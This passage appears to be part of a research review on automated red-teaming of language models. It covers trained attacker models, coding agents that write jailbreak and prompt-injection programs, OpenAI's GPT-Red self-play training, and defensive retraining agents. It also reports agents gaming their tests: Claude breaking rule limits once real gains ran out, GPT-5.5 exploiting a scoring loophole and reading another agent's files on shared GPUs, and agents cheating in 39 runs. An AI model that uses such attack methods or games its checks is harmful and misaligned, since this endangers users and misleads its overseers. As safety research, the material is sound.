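Expert attackers have continued to succeed so far, though they sometimes need far longer. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on testing at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), Davies (2025) reported that the institute had found jailbreaks in every frontier system it tested. For some models, the time needed rose from ten minutes to seven hours within six months. Davies attributes this change to developers' work on safeguards, although it resembles the decline Panfilov and colleagues predicted. He found that the models' scores on capability tests were only weakly related to their resistance to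 jailbreaks (R² = 0.097), accounting for less than a tenth of the variation.

In the 2025 experiment, the corresponding figure was 0.80. The two results are less contradictory than they look, because Panfilov and colleagues calculated theirs after excluding the outliers, and their targets ranged from a model with half a billion parameters to o3. Frontier models presumably differ much less in ability, so other differences can matter more, especially how much work each developer has put into its safeguards. Within this narrower group, a model's capability is a poor guide to how hard it is to jailbreak, and a successor is harder to jailbreak mainly if its developer has strengthened its safeguards.

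### Small attackers trained for the task

The attackers used to produce the curve relied on general ability, and nobody had trained them to attack. In 2025, Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, did train small open-weight models to attack. It used reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and training adjusts its parameters to favour those that earn a reward. On a set of 48 high-risk tasks, the trained attackers succeeded on 78% against GPT-5-main, the faster version of GPT-5, 90% against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 92% against Claude Sonnet 4.

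The last figure is for Claude Sonnet 4, which gave a top-scoring reply to only two of 70 requests when Hagendorff and colleagues attacked it with four much larger reasoning models. The two studies used different requests, numbers of attempts and standards of success, so their percentages are not directly comparable. But differences in grading would have to be very large to explain the gap. The model's refusal training largely stopped general-purpose attackers following a page of instructions, but it did not stop much smaller attackers that had been trained through practice.

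The result is also far above what the capability-gap curve predicts. In a hypothetical but reasonable case, the attacker scores 40% on MMLU-Pro and the target scores 85%. The gap is then −2.14, and the curve predicts success on about 2% of requests with the published *b*, or 12% with the higher value.

Training can make up for so much because most of what MMLU-Pro measures isn't needed for an attack. An untrained attacker uses its general ability to work out, within a conversation, what might sway the target. A trained attacker has already learned this by trial and error, and its parameters hold the result. An earlier study with co-authors from Transluce, *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents* (Li, Chowdhury and colleagues), calls this "amortized" search. Its method starts with a model that works backwards from a given answer to the kinds of prompt that might have produced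 it. Reinforcement learning then improves the prompts, favouring those that make the target more likely to give the answer. The search takes a lot of computation, but most of it happens once, during training, and the model can then propose prompts for a new task without starting the search again.

A small attacker model needs to know little beyond what works on its particular target. It doesn't need to know how to make a dangerous substance, because the target supplies that knowledge, and it doesn't need a general talent for persuasion. Training with reward can also make an attacker too narrow, as happened in the 2022 experiment by Perez and colleagues. Such an attacker could have a very high success rate and still reveal only one weakness, which the developer might fix quickly.

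### Whether the two results conflict

The measurements don't conflict, because the curve describes attackers that use general ability and a fixed method, while Transluce changed its attackers by training them. Panfilov and colleagues had warned that their framework, which uses an exam score as a proxy for attacking skill, might not capture the improvement if training could turn a weak model into a much stronger attacker. They also found that a better attack method shifts the curve without changing its slope much. Training might do the same on a larger scale, in which case the more capable of two equally trained attackers would still do better.

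Transluce's result shows that a weak model can break a strong one, which does contradict a broader reading of the curve. An outsider with a small model and enough attempts may do better than one with a much more capable model and no training. The result is more encouraging for developers, because an older model could still be useful against its successor if they trained it for the job. A system such as Anvil, in which Claude does the searching, depends more directly on how capable Claude is.

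It is less certain how long a trained attacker stays useful. According to Panfilov and colleagues, earlier attackers trained against one target often did badly against newer ones. If that still holds, developers and outsiders would both have to retrain their attackers for each new model. A developer could do this before release, but an outsider would have to wait for the release and then train against a service that monitors its users, unless training against an open-weight substitute also worked against the new model.

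Several groups have since trained attackers in ways that might keep them effective for longer. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) describes training an attacker with reinforcement learning on a wide range of goals, then testing it on goals that were absent from its training and measured differently. The attacker started as a model with ordinary safety training, but reinforcement learning still made it an effective red teamer, so training can make a model willing to attack as well as better at it. *David vs. Goliath* (2026), which studied attacks by one AI agent on another, found that ready-made open-weight models could learn to attack effectively just by interacting with the test environment.

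OpenAI has published the strongest evidence that training a model to attack matters more than its general ability. *GPT-Red* (2026) covers tests of prompt injection, in which an AI agent reads an instruction hidden in a web page, file or email and wrongly obeys it. It reports that the company's trained attacker had a higher average success rate than frontier models that were only given instructions, and a much higher one than human red teamers.

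This evidence does not separate the effect of training an attacker from the effect of its underlying model. To do that, a researcher would have to train attackers of several sizes with the same budget and test them on the same targets. If larger attackers still succeeded more often after training, each new generation of models would still produce better attackers. If training made the attackers about equally successful, access to the target and money for attempts would matter more than having the newest model, and restricting that model would do less to limit outsiders.

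### Newer targets and targets with classifiers

Work on newer models gives more reason to doubt that a successor is automatically harder to break. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) reports an automated campaign against three of Anthropic's models. Five judge models from different companies rechecked each apparent success, and at least four had to confirm it. Opus 4.8 gave 1,315 confirmed harmful answers and Fable 5 gave 620. Fable 5.1, the newest of the three, gave 1,282, about twice as many as Fable 5, its immediate predecessor.

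Nearly all the confirmed jailbreaks came from adaptive attacks, usually within the first one or two revisions. The three models differed more when the attacker sent a single persuasive message and couldn't revise it. This worked in 3.1% of cases on Opus 4.8, 0.7% on Fable 5 and 9.5% on Fable 5.1. A developer that tested only with fixed prompts could conclude that one model was more than ten times as safe as another, even though an attacker that revises its prompts would succeed against both at much more similar rates.

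*AutoPI* (2026) argues that a model's robustness to prompt injection depends more on its family than on its raw capability. The study used one open-weight model, Qwen3.6-35B, to write and judge all the attacks on two targets, a copy of itself and Anthropic's Haiku 5.5. Before any adaptation, the attacks worked in 10.4% of scenarios on Qwen and 4.1% on Haiku. Using the same attacker throughout makes the targets easier to compare, but the experiment can't show what a more capable attacker would have achieved. The researchers left out the strongest frontier models because hundreds of attempts per scenario would have cost too much.

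The curve compares the attacker only with the model that writes the answer, but the attacker also has to get past any classifier. A successor might be far more capable than its predecessor but have a classifier of about the same strength. UK AISI used automated search to find universal jailbreaks against both Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers and the input classifier for GPT-5. When a classifier protects the target, the target's exam score may be a poor predictor of how hard the whole system is to break, and the number of attempts the attacker can make may matter more than how capable it is.

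## Coding agents that write attack software

An attacker model can write a program that generates attacks instead of composing each message to the target itself. A coding agent, such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, is a language model with a scaffold that lets it edit files and run programs, so it can write the attack program, measure how well the attacks work and improve the program. Other people can then run the finished program on new targets without the agent.

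*Claudini* (Panfilov, Romov and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed experiment of this kind. Panfilov also led the 2025 study of capability gaps. The researchers had coding agents improve a family of attacks that people had developed by hand over several years. These attacks need access to the target model's parameters, which they use to search for a short string of text that makes the model give a chosen output.

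### The research loop

The agent started with working code for 33 published attack methods and a list of their scores. In each round it read the earlier results, proposed a variant, wrote it as a program, ran it and recorded the score. Every program had the same compute budget, so none could score higher just by searching for longer. People stepped in only if the agent got stuck or started to cheat. In most of the experiments the agent was Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code, which gave Claudini its name.

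The score was a loss, a number that falls as the chosen output becomes more probable. A loss is more informative than a judge's verdict of success or failure, because the agent can see whether its latest change helped a little even when the attack fails.

The researchers then tested the finished programs on material the agent had not seen. In one experiment, they also tested the programs on models the agent had not used to develop them.

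### Results against earlier methods

GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B is an open-weight classifier from OpenAI that decides whether a message breaks a safety policy supplied by the company using it. Claude developed its programs on one harmful request. The researchers then tested them on 40 others about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, allowing 300 times as much computation per attack. The best published method got the classifier to pass 19 of the 40 requests as safe (48%). Claude's best programs from two separate runs got 30 (75%) and 32 (80%) through.

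The researchers picked each run's best program by its result on those same 40 requests, which probably overstates its performance a little. But both runs produced large improvements with very different programs, so luck is unlikely to explain them. Even if a request passes the classifier, the model behind it may still refuse to give a harmful answer.

An earlier abstract of *Claudini* gives 40% for Claude's programs and 10% or less for published methods. The published methods also score far higher in the later version, so the test presumably changed, and the rise from 40% to 80% does not measure the agent's progress.

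In a second experiment, Claude wrote programs to make three small open-weight models produce random sequences of tokens. Random text has no meaning for a program to exploit, so a program can only score better by searching better. The researchers then used these programs for prompt injection against Meta-SecAlign-70B, which Meta trained to resist such attacks. In each of 50 tests, the model received an ordinary instruction from a user and a document containing an attack meant to make it print one fixed word instead. Claude's best program succeeded in every test, compared with 82% for the best published method after automatic tuning.

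That is a striking result for programs developed on a different task and different models, though getting a model to print one word is a much smaller achievement than getting an agent to leak a file. The researchers also fed the attacks to the model directly as tokens. Some of the strings might split into different tokens if entered as ordinary text, and might then fail.

The tuning gave the published methods a fair chance, because standard optimisation software tried 100 combinations of settings for each of 25 methods. Claude still overtook the best of them in its sixth experiment. Over five small models, Claude's best programs had an average loss of 1.85, compared with 2.51 for the best tuned method. But its advantage varied between models, and published methods had the lowest loss on two of the five, including Llama 2 7B, on which Claude had run 44 of its 100 experiments.

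### Claude, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.6 as agents

The researchers repeated the random-text experiment with other agents, including GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.6, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The losses below are for new random targets on Qwen2.5 7B, one of the small models. Lower is better.

| Who developed the program | Loss | Best success rate against SecAlign-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.26 | 100% |
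| Kimi K2.6 | 0.24 | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | 2.10 | 92% |
| People, with automatic tuning | 2.45 | 82% |

A fourth agent, GLM-5.1, reached a loss of 3.64, which beat the published methods only when they used their original settings. Against the smaller 8-billion-parameter SecAlign model, Kimi did slightly better than Claude, 92% to 84%. The two agents had independently arrived at the same algorithm, and their versions differed almost only in settings.

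Within eight attempts, GPT-5.5 found a loophole that gave it an excellent score on the random-text task without building a better attack, and the researchers told it to stop using the loophole. On SecAlign, the program that used the loophole did worse than the tuned published methods. The ranking of the agents is tentative because Claude, GPT-5.5 and Kimi ran in different software and the comparison seems to rest on one run each.

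Kimi's result matters most for outsiders, who could have obtained equally good attack programs from it even if Anthropic and OpenAI had kept their best coding models from the public. The researchers used Kimi through a $20 subscription and ran the experiments on five data-centre GPUs.

### How much the agents invented

To find out how much the agents relied on earlier work, the researchers reran Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 with internet access but with one older method in place of the full library. Opus's best loss during development rose from 0.12 to 2.12, and GPT-5.5's from 1.06 to 6.03. Opus found and used another published method online. Its loss of 2.12 was better than that of the strongest published method at its original settings (3.78) but worse than that method's loss after tuning (1.70). GPT-5.5 mostly kept adjusting the one method it had. It also noticed that a Claude agent was using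 the same GPUs, read that agent's programs and tried to build on them, so the researchers stopped the run and restarted it from an earlier point.

Even with the full library, the agents mainly combined parts of known methods and adjusted settings. Their few new ideas were mostly ways to get a stalled search improving again. *Claudini* attributes this limited novelty partly to its scaffold, which required agents to run a complete attack to test any idea, whereas a human researcher can test smaller pieces. The paper regards its results as a lower bound on what such agents can do.

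Whether a method is original makes little difference to someone who wants to break a safeguard, but the dependence on a library matters because each published attack can become material for an agent. *RedDarwin* (Ma, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found a similar effect against a closed model, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. An agent running on Kimi K3 got answers to 25% of 20 harmful requests without a library, 50% with a library of published attacks, and 75% when the library also held versions that an agent had improved.

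Agents also game their scores. After about 95 versions in one of the runs against OpenAI's classifier, Claude had run out of real improvements and began to break the rules of the test, for example by using longer strings than allowed. Its development score improved a lot, but its results on new requests did not. A developer that relies on such an agent therefore needs tests the agent cannot see.

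### Closed models

Users of a closed model can send it messages but cannot download its parameters, so they can't run *Claudini*'s programs on it. The programs did work on new models, but the researchers ran them with full access to each one. *Claudini* reports no attempt to use text produced on an open-weight model against a closed one, so it is no evidence that outsiders could break GPT or Claude this way.

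A developer has the parameters of its own unreleased model and could run such programs on it before release. This gives the developer an advantage over outsiders, unless it protects the model with an open-weight classifier, which outsiders could download and attack with full access.

Coding agents can also write attack programs that need only ordinary access to the target model. In *AutoRISE* (Gautam, Bahramali and Atluri, 2026), three Microsoft researchers had Claude Code repeatedly rewrite a program that sends prompts to a target and receives a verdict from three judge models. They ran it for 150 five-minute rounds against GPT-5.4 and o4-mini and collected 200 prompts that had worked. When they sent all 200 to each model again, 12.2% worked on GPT-5.4 and 26.8% on o4-mini. On GPT-5.2, which the agent had not used for development, 8.5% worked. None of the public collections of jailbreaks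 or harmful requests they tested for comparison had a success rate above 1.4% on either GPT model. This run and a similar one against weaker models cost $116 in total.

The same study gives some evidence that agents attack more successfully when they can write software. Against GPT-4.1, an agent that could change only numerical settings reached an average success rate of 46% in the later rounds. The rate was 64% when the agent could add new prompt templates and 79% when it could rewrite the whole program. Each figure comes from a single run.

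An agent can also revise its prompts for each request. When Ma and colleagues allowed their agent ten queries per request, GPT-5.6 Sol gave harmful answers to all 50 test requests, Claude Sonnet 5 to 92% and Gemini 3.8 Flash to 80%. A single AI judge decided what counted as success, and the agent had practised on a model closely related to GPT-5.6 Sol. The requests were general, and the test did not require a universal jailbreak. Even so, these rates suggest that refusal training gives little protection against such an agent, whether or not the agent has access to the model's internals.

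### Agents that build defences

A developer can give an agent the opposite task of changing a model until attacks fail. Much of the work can be the same for both tasks. *Agent Hacks Agents* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) used a similar loop to find weaknesses in coding agents. The loop had a 47.0% success rate on new tests, compared with 32.8% for the best earlier method. Repairs based on its findings cut attack success on one set of tests by 41 percentage points.

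*A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes an automated alignment agent built in Anthropic's fellowship programme. The agent starts from one example of a model behaving badly and forms hypotheses about which other requests would cause the same failure. For each hypothesis, it generates 20 harmful requests and 20 similar but harmless ones. It then retrains the model on a mixture of these and ordinary training data, measures the result and adjusts the mixture. It aims for a failure rate below 5%, with at most one percentage point lost on general tests and as few wrongful refusals as possible.

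The researchers tried A3 on three faults in Qwen2.5 7B: agreeing with users' mistakes, political bias, and giving in to jailbreaks that combine several simple tricks. On the jailbreaks, A3 did better than a simpler method that did not adapt its examples, which left a failure rate of 19% on familiar kinds of attack and 12.7% on unfamiliar kinds. On an independent test of agreeing with users' mistakes, A3 cut the rate from 68% to 42% with almost no loss of general ability. The researchers give no independent test for jailbreaks, so that result depends on attacks A3 generated itself. A3 worked less well in their one trial on another model, Llama 3.1 8B. That model lost its general abilities so easily that A3 had to use 85% of the training mixture to preserve them, and the failure rate fell by only a little over two points.

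In November 2026 Skye and Eam ran a small experiment inspired by Anthropic's Anvil. They gave GPT-6.1 Sol a version of Google's Gemma 4 12B from which someone had removed the refusals, and 12 hours on one GPU to make it safe again. The agent wrote example conversations, trained a fresh copy of the model on them, studied the score and tried again. They then tested the version it chose on 337 new questions and had another model grade each answer three times:

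| Version of Gemma | Gradings that found harmful help | Gradings that found a wrongful refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Google's release | 26 of 663 | 8 of 348 |
| Refusals removed | 470 of 663 | 0 of 348 |
| Retrained by GPT-6.1 Sol | 1 of 663 | 25 of 348 |

The retrained model gave less harmful help than Google's release. But it wrongly refused 7.2% of the time, which exceeded the experiment's limit of a five-point increase in wrong refusals. It had met that limit on the questions the agent could practise on. The questions came from two public collections and did not cover biology or medicine. Nobody reports trying to jailbreak the model afterwards. *Claudini* argues that any new defence should at least withstand attacks that an agent has developed against it, but neither this experiment nor A3 includes that test.

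Chen, Wen and Kirchner tested their defences more widely in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. Teams of Claude Opus 4.8 agents worked on ten faults in small open-weight models, including jailbreaks and prompt injection. On tests the agents had never seen, their best methods improved on the untrained models for all ten faults. An AI auditor that invented new scenarios also found less bad behaviour in nearly every case. As in Claudini, earlier research seemed to help. When the agents worked on flattery without a survey of published methods, they achieved 20.7% of the possible improvement, compared with 29.4% when they had the survey, though each condition was run only once.

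The improvements may have made the models worse at following instructions. Their scores for this fell in all ten cases, by about ten to twelve points for jailbreaks, prompt injection and three other faults. Each fall was within its margin of error, but ten falls out of ten are unlikely to be chance. The agents also cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, usually by rerunning the same method in the hope of getting a better score by chance.

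One part of the study comes close to using a current model to protect the next one. Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 retrain an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model (158 to 156 on one general index). This early version had not yet had most of Anthropic's alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet tried more than 50 sets of training data. The best set, with only about 2,400 examples, brought the model to 65% on an automated audit of all ten faults, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. Sonnet had used the same kind of audit to guide its search, so 65% may overstate the improvement. The audit also covered much more than jailbreaks, and the combined score does not measure how well the retrained model would resist an attacker that kept revising its attempts.

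## GPT-Red: OpenAI's attacker model for training GPT-5.6

Chen and colleagues tested their method on an early version of a model, but OpenAI has used one generation of model to protect the next in a released product. In July 2026 it described making GPT-Red, its attacker model for training GPT-5.6, by further training GPT-5.5. The technical paper, *GPT-Red*, reports that this took roughly as much compute as OpenAI uses for reinforcement learning on a production model, and calls it the largest published safety training run of its kind.

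GPT-Red specialises in prompt injection, a term OpenAI uses for two kinds of attack. An indirect injection reaches an agent through material it reads while it works. A direct injection comes from the user, who tries to override rules set by the application's developer, such as a rule never to reveal a PIN. Neither has to involve a request for harmful help. For example, agents ordinarily send files, and sending one is a failure only if the wrong person asked for it.

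### How the training works

OpenAI trained the attacker and the defenders together through self-play, a kind of reinforcement learning in which models improve by competing with one another.

Each round starts with an ordinary task of the kind OpenAI already uses for training, such as searching the web, handling email or editing code. The software picks a defender to do the task, a place where an outsider could plausibly insert text, and a goal for the attacker, such as getting the defender to send simulated private data to an outside address. GPT-Red usually gets the user's latest message and the original text in that place. It can rewrite one search result, for example, but it can't alter the search tool.

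GPT-Red drafts an attack and tries it on the defender. In some rounds it gets a full record of what the defender did. It can revise the draft until it settles on a final version or runs out of time, and it can write programs that test many variants at once. Only the final version is scored. Programs and judge models check that it follows the rules, and an attack that breaks them gets no reward. The defender then encounters the final attack partway through its task and continues from there. Reinforcement learning updates both models based on the result.

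OpenAI gave a helpful-only model without special training a fixed number of attempts to attack a GPT-5 model. The attacker succeeded more often when it revised its attack based on earlier replies than when it made each attempt independently, especially when it had many attempts.

### The objective

OpenAI describes the rewards in words. In simplified form, the two sides have these aims:

Attacker: maximise E[*v* × *s*]

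Defender: maximise E[(1 − *s*) × *t*]

E is the average over many rounds. *v* is 1 if the attack kept to the rules, *s* is 1 if it achieved its goal, and *t* is 1 if the defender completed the user's original task; each is 0 otherwise.

Because the formula includes *t*, the defender earns a reward only if it ignores the injected instruction and still finishes the job. A model that refuses every task gets zero, the same as one that obeys the attacker. If OpenAI had rewarded resistance alone, which would be 1 − *s*, a model that refused every task would have received the full reward in every round because it would never obey an injection. Training would then have given it no incentive to stop refusing.

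Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, applied self-play to jailbreaks. They began from a stricter contest, in which whatever one side gains the other loses:

min over π₁, max over π₂: E[*r*(*x*, *y*)]

Here π₁ is the attacker's policy, or how it chooses prompts, and π₂ is the defender's policy for answering them. *x* is the prompt, *y* is the answer, and *r* is a judge model's score between −1 and 1. The attacker tries to minimize the average score, and the defender tries to maximize it. Harmful answers score below zero, and a plain refusal scores zero because it is safe but useless.

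Liu and colleagues prove that if training reached an equilibrium, where neither side could do better by changing only its own policy, the defender would answer every prompt safely. The defender can always get a reward of zero by refusing, so its average reward can't be negative at equilibrium. If some prompt drew a harmful answer, the attacker would send it every time and make that average negative, so no such prompt can exist. The proof relies on the judge's definition of safety, and real training doesn't reach an exact equilibrium.

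A model that refuses everything would also satisfy this guarantee, and an attacker that sends only harmful requests encourages this, because refusing is then always a good response. Liu and colleagues therefore had their attacker work on equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests, and make the harmless ones look suspicious. They rewarded the defender for refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones, and penalised the opposite, so a model that refuses everything gains nothing overall from this part of the reward. When they tested a rival defence called LLM-LAT on Llama 3.1 8B, it almost eliminated harmful answers, but on one test the share of harmless requests that the model answered fell from 92.4% to 0.4%.

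### Many defenders

In OpenAI's early trials with a single defender, the attacker often settled on one narrow type of attack, as did the attacker in Perez and colleagues' 2022 experiment. Training only the attacker made it better against the defender it practised on but worse against others. OpenAI therefore trained GPT-Red against many defenders with different weaknesses. In one test with nine defenders, attacks that worked on one often failed on another, which suggests that the attacker was adapting to each defender.

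Liu and colleagues measured the same effect. When they trained only the attacker, 86.3% of its attacks used the same tactic. With self-play, no tactic accounted for more than 30%.

Attackers also learned to exploit the scoring. In one example, a rule forbade Unicode symbols, and the attacker asked for a reply in Chinese. The checking program counted the Chinese characters as a violation, although this was not a real security failure. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report for that model, describes later versions of these tests with clearer grading that is harder to exploit.

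### From GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.6

OpenAI had already used weaker predecessors of GPT-Red to train earlier models. This practice began with GPT-5.3 according to the company's announcement, *GPT-Red*, but with GPT-5.2 according to the technical paper. The finished attacker trained against models up to and including GPT-5.5 and could break nearly all of them. OpenAI then used it to write injections for training GPT-5.6.

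The system card gives scores for two older tests, which use fixed collections of known indirect attacks. One collection hides them in connected services such as email and calendars, the other in search results and the output of other software. These are the shares of attacks that each model resisted:

| Model | Connected services | Search and other software |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 64.9% | 42.3% |
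| GPT-5.2 | 97.1% | 56.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 99.8% | 69.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | no figure |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 91.0% |

Sol is the most capable of the three GPT-5.6 models. The cheaper Terra and Luna resisted 94.6% and 89.7% of the attacks in the second collection.

Resistance clearly improved, but it's hard to tell how much trained attackers contributed. The largest jump on connected services came with GPT-5.2, when OpenAI was not yet using trained attackers, if the announcement has the date right. OpenAI was already using other robustness training by then, as it had for GPT-5.1.

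A smaller controlled experiment gives better evidence for the method. OpenAI trained copies of a small GPT-5 model against three kinds of attacker: one that only had instructions, one that could also revise its attacks against the defender, and one that learned through self-play. The defender trained against the self-play attacker improved fastest and became the most resistant to direct injections that OpenAI had kept out of training.

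### Tests against people and working systems

OpenAI compared GPT-Red with human attackers on scenarios from a public competition in indirect prompt injection, which the security company Gray Swan ran with government institutes and several AI developers. The human side of the comparison is more credible because the competition was large. In it, 464 people made more than 272,000 attacks on 13 models, according to *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026).

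OpenAI rebuilt the scenarios on its own systems, with GPT-5.1 as the target, and had GPT-Red write new attacks to replace the human ones. None of the scenarios had been part of GPT-Red's training. It succeeded in 84% of them, compared with 13% for people.

Training explains only part of the difference. An ordinary GPT-5.5 did about as well as people when it had to write attacks without testing them. When OpenAI let it test drafts on the target, it did much better, though still worse than GPT-Red. The human competitors also had to keep the user from noticing the hijacking. If OpenAI's copy of the test dropped that condition, the comparison would favour GPT-Red further. According to the technical paper, people may still find new scenarios or types of attack that GPT-Red would miss.

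A second test used a vending machine in OpenAI's office. An AI agent called Vendy, built by Andon Labs, runs the machine by talking to customers on Slack, setting prices and ordering stock. OpenAI gave GPT-Red a description of the system and a close simulation to practise on, then let it attack the real agent. GPT-Red achieved all three of its goals. It got Vendy to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, to order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and to cancel another customer's order. OpenAI disclosed the weaknesses, and new safeguards were being tested when it published the results.

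The attack carried over from a simulation to a working product, a step that few such experiments test. But most outsiders wouldn't have an accurate simulation of the system they wanted to attack, so they would have to practise on the real one, where someone might notice.

For the third test, OpenAI had GPT-Red and an ordinary GPT-5.5 attack a Codex coding agent running on GPT-5.4 mini. Both attackers had the same software and ten data-theft tasks that were new to them, and could apply what they learned on one task to the next. Over three runs each, they made similar progress on the easy tasks. GPT-5.5 stalled on the harder ones, while GPT-Red kept finding attacks and used less text. Since GPT-Red began as GPT-5.5, this is good evidence that the extra training improved its skill and not just its willingness to attack, at least on these ten tasks.

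### How robust GPT-5.6 became

OpenAI's best-known figure is that GPT-5.6 Sol fails on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections. The company also tracked one class of direct attack, in which the attacker passes off its own text as the model's reasoning. An early version of GPT-Red discovered this attack, and outside researchers found it independently. The attack succeeded about 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 and under 10% on GPT-5.6 Sol. The technical paper's figure for GPT-5.6 is 4.1%.

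Indirect injections succeed more often. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives average success rates of 3.77% for Sol, 3.32% for Terra and 2.94% for Luna. In these tests GPT-Red could practise on the target, which lacked the additional protections it has in OpenAI's products, so a real attacker would probably succeed less often.

All of these are rates per attempt. Even at 0.05%, a thousand independent attempts would have a 39% chance of succeeding at least once.

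A more serious limitation is that GPT-5.6 had trained on attacks from GPT-Red, the same model that was now testing it. During self-play, GPT-Red's success rate dropped whenever the defenders learned to block its current approach, then recovered when it found another. It couldn't recover this way against GPT-5.6 because its own training had ended by then. It could revise an attack during a test, but it had never trained against this model. OpenAI could find out how much of GPT-5.6's resistance would last by restarting self-play with GPT-5.6 as one of the defenders and seeing how far GPT-Red's success rate climbed.

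OpenAI did make some of its tests less familiar by training GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of a set of GPT-Red's attacks and testing it on the stronger half. It also left out of the training one dataset from each area, such as web search, and everything to do with coding agents. On these tests GPT-5.6 resisted more than half of the attacks, and 89% at best. These results show that the model's near-perfect resistance on other tests depends on which attacks it faces. They don't indicate how often an ordinary attack would work, because OpenAI chose strong attacks for these tests.

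GPT-5.6 also resisted all the human attacks from the 2025 competition, apart from one that OpenAI considers wrongly graded. But people had written those attacks against older models and could not revise them for GPT-5.6.

### Outside tests

Anthropic published a less favourable comparison in its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5. The test came from Gray Swan, which had built a new set of 28 scenarios with government institutes and AI developers. It consists of 1,130 human-written attacks, selected because they worked on many different models. The table sets the chance that an attacker succeeds within 15 attempts beside OpenAI's results for GPT-Red:

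| Model | GPT-Red's indirect attacks, per attempt | Gray Swan's attacks, within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | no figure | 20.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.77% | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3.32% | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 2.94% | 43.9% |

On Gray Swan's attacks, Sol was hardly any safer than GPT-5.5, even though it had trained on attacks from the finished GPT-Red. The three GPT-5.6 models also ranked in the opposite order from their ranking against GPT-Red. Luna did slightly better than the others against GPT-Red but was more than twice as vulnerable as Sol to attacks from people. A developer that relied on GPT-Red alone would not have known this.

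Anthropic competes with OpenAI, and its own Opus 5 did best, at 2.0%. But the test conditions don't seem to have favoured Opus 5, because Anthropic tested its own models without extra safeguards and the others through their public services, which may have had some. The attacks were fixed, so an attacker able to adapt would probably succeed against Sol more than 20% of the time.

Training against automated attackers may still be useful despite this result, because GPT-5.5 had already benefited from GPT-Red's forerunners and the comparison covers only the latest step. The improvement since GPT-5.1 is probably real. Attacks succeeded up to 92% of the time against models such as GPT-5.1 on an older Gray Swan test, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, though the two tests use different attacks and numbers of attempts. The security expert Bruce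 Schneier takes a similar view of the new figures in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier on Security, 2026). He thinks prompt injection can't be prevented in general but that developers are getting much better at blocking it in specific cases.

Liu and colleagues found a similar unevenness in small open-weight models. In their version of self-play, one model plays both attacker and defender, and the attacker sends a single prompt per round. On a public collection of disguised harmful requests, self-play cut the share that Qwen2.5 14B answered harmfully from 74.2% to 37.2%, while comparable training on a fixed set of attacks cut it only to 50.5%. Self-play also halved the success rate of the method that originally needed about twenty tries, from 21.8% to 10.8%. It helped much less against X-Teaming, which, unlike the attacker used in training, plans over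 several turns. X-Teaming's success rate fell from 76% to 66%, and on the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen only from 88% to 80%.

The extra safety can also make a model less useful. The Qwen 14B model's score on an instruction-following test fell from 36.9 to 21.0 when it was not also trained on ordinary conversations. With that additional training, the score rose slightly, to 38.1, but the model resisted somewhat fewer attacks. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 kept its normal abilities and did not start refusing legitimate requests, though its announcement gives no figures.

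### Harmful requests from users

GPT-Red's training included some jailbreaks, in which the attacker steers a conversation towards help that the defender should refuse. OpenAI scored these by how close the answer came to the most harmful one possible. It also rejected attacks that already contained the dangerous material and only asked for, say, a translation. But GPT-Red trained less on jailbreaks than on prompt injection, and GPT-5.6's gains against prompt injection do not seem to have carried over to jailbreaks. In OpenAI's tests with attackers that adapt over several turns, GPT-5.6 Sol resisted jailbreaks about as well as GPT-5.5. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), which covers the versions released in August, also finds their jailbreak resistance comparable to that of their recent predecessors.

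These tests cover only refusal training, without the classifiers that protect the deployed model. OpenAI used over 700,000 Nvidia A100-equivalent GPU hours on a separate automated search for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6.

OpenAI has since used trained attackers more widely against jailbreaks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in September, reports a test on biology, violence and hacking in which GPT-Red and other attacker models wrote the prompts. GPT-6 Astra refused far more reliably than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI acknowledges that the comparison favours Astra, because the attackers had designed the prompts to break earlier models. However, half of the prompts came from an attacker that had supplied nothing for Astra's training.

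A second, more convincing test used adaptive attackers that were also absent from training and quite different from the ones OpenAI had trained with. Astra passed only if it gave no harmful help in any of a set number of attempts, and it did better than earlier models.

Astra raised resistance to GPT-Red's indirect prompt injections from 96.23% to 99.79%, cutting the failure rate by a factor of about 18. Its resistance to direct prompt injections reached 99.99%. With scores this high, GPT-Red's tests can hardly distinguish one model from the next, so measuring further progress will take a stronger attacker or one that OpenAI did not build.

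## Anvil: Claude used to test Claude's safeguards

OpenAI needed a large training run to make its attacker model. Anvil, the automated red-teaming system Anthropic announced in November 2026, instead relies mainly on abilities that Claude models already have and on a scaffold that lets many Claude sessions attack the same target at once. According to 智东西's *Anthropic新AI红客来了！只用人类1/235的请求量，就找到严重漏洞* (2026), a report in the Chinese technology press, Anthropic tested Anvil in three areas: biological weapons, hacking, and leaks of Claude's hidden reasoning. In all three, Anvil found more weaknesses than human red teamers did, or found them much faster.

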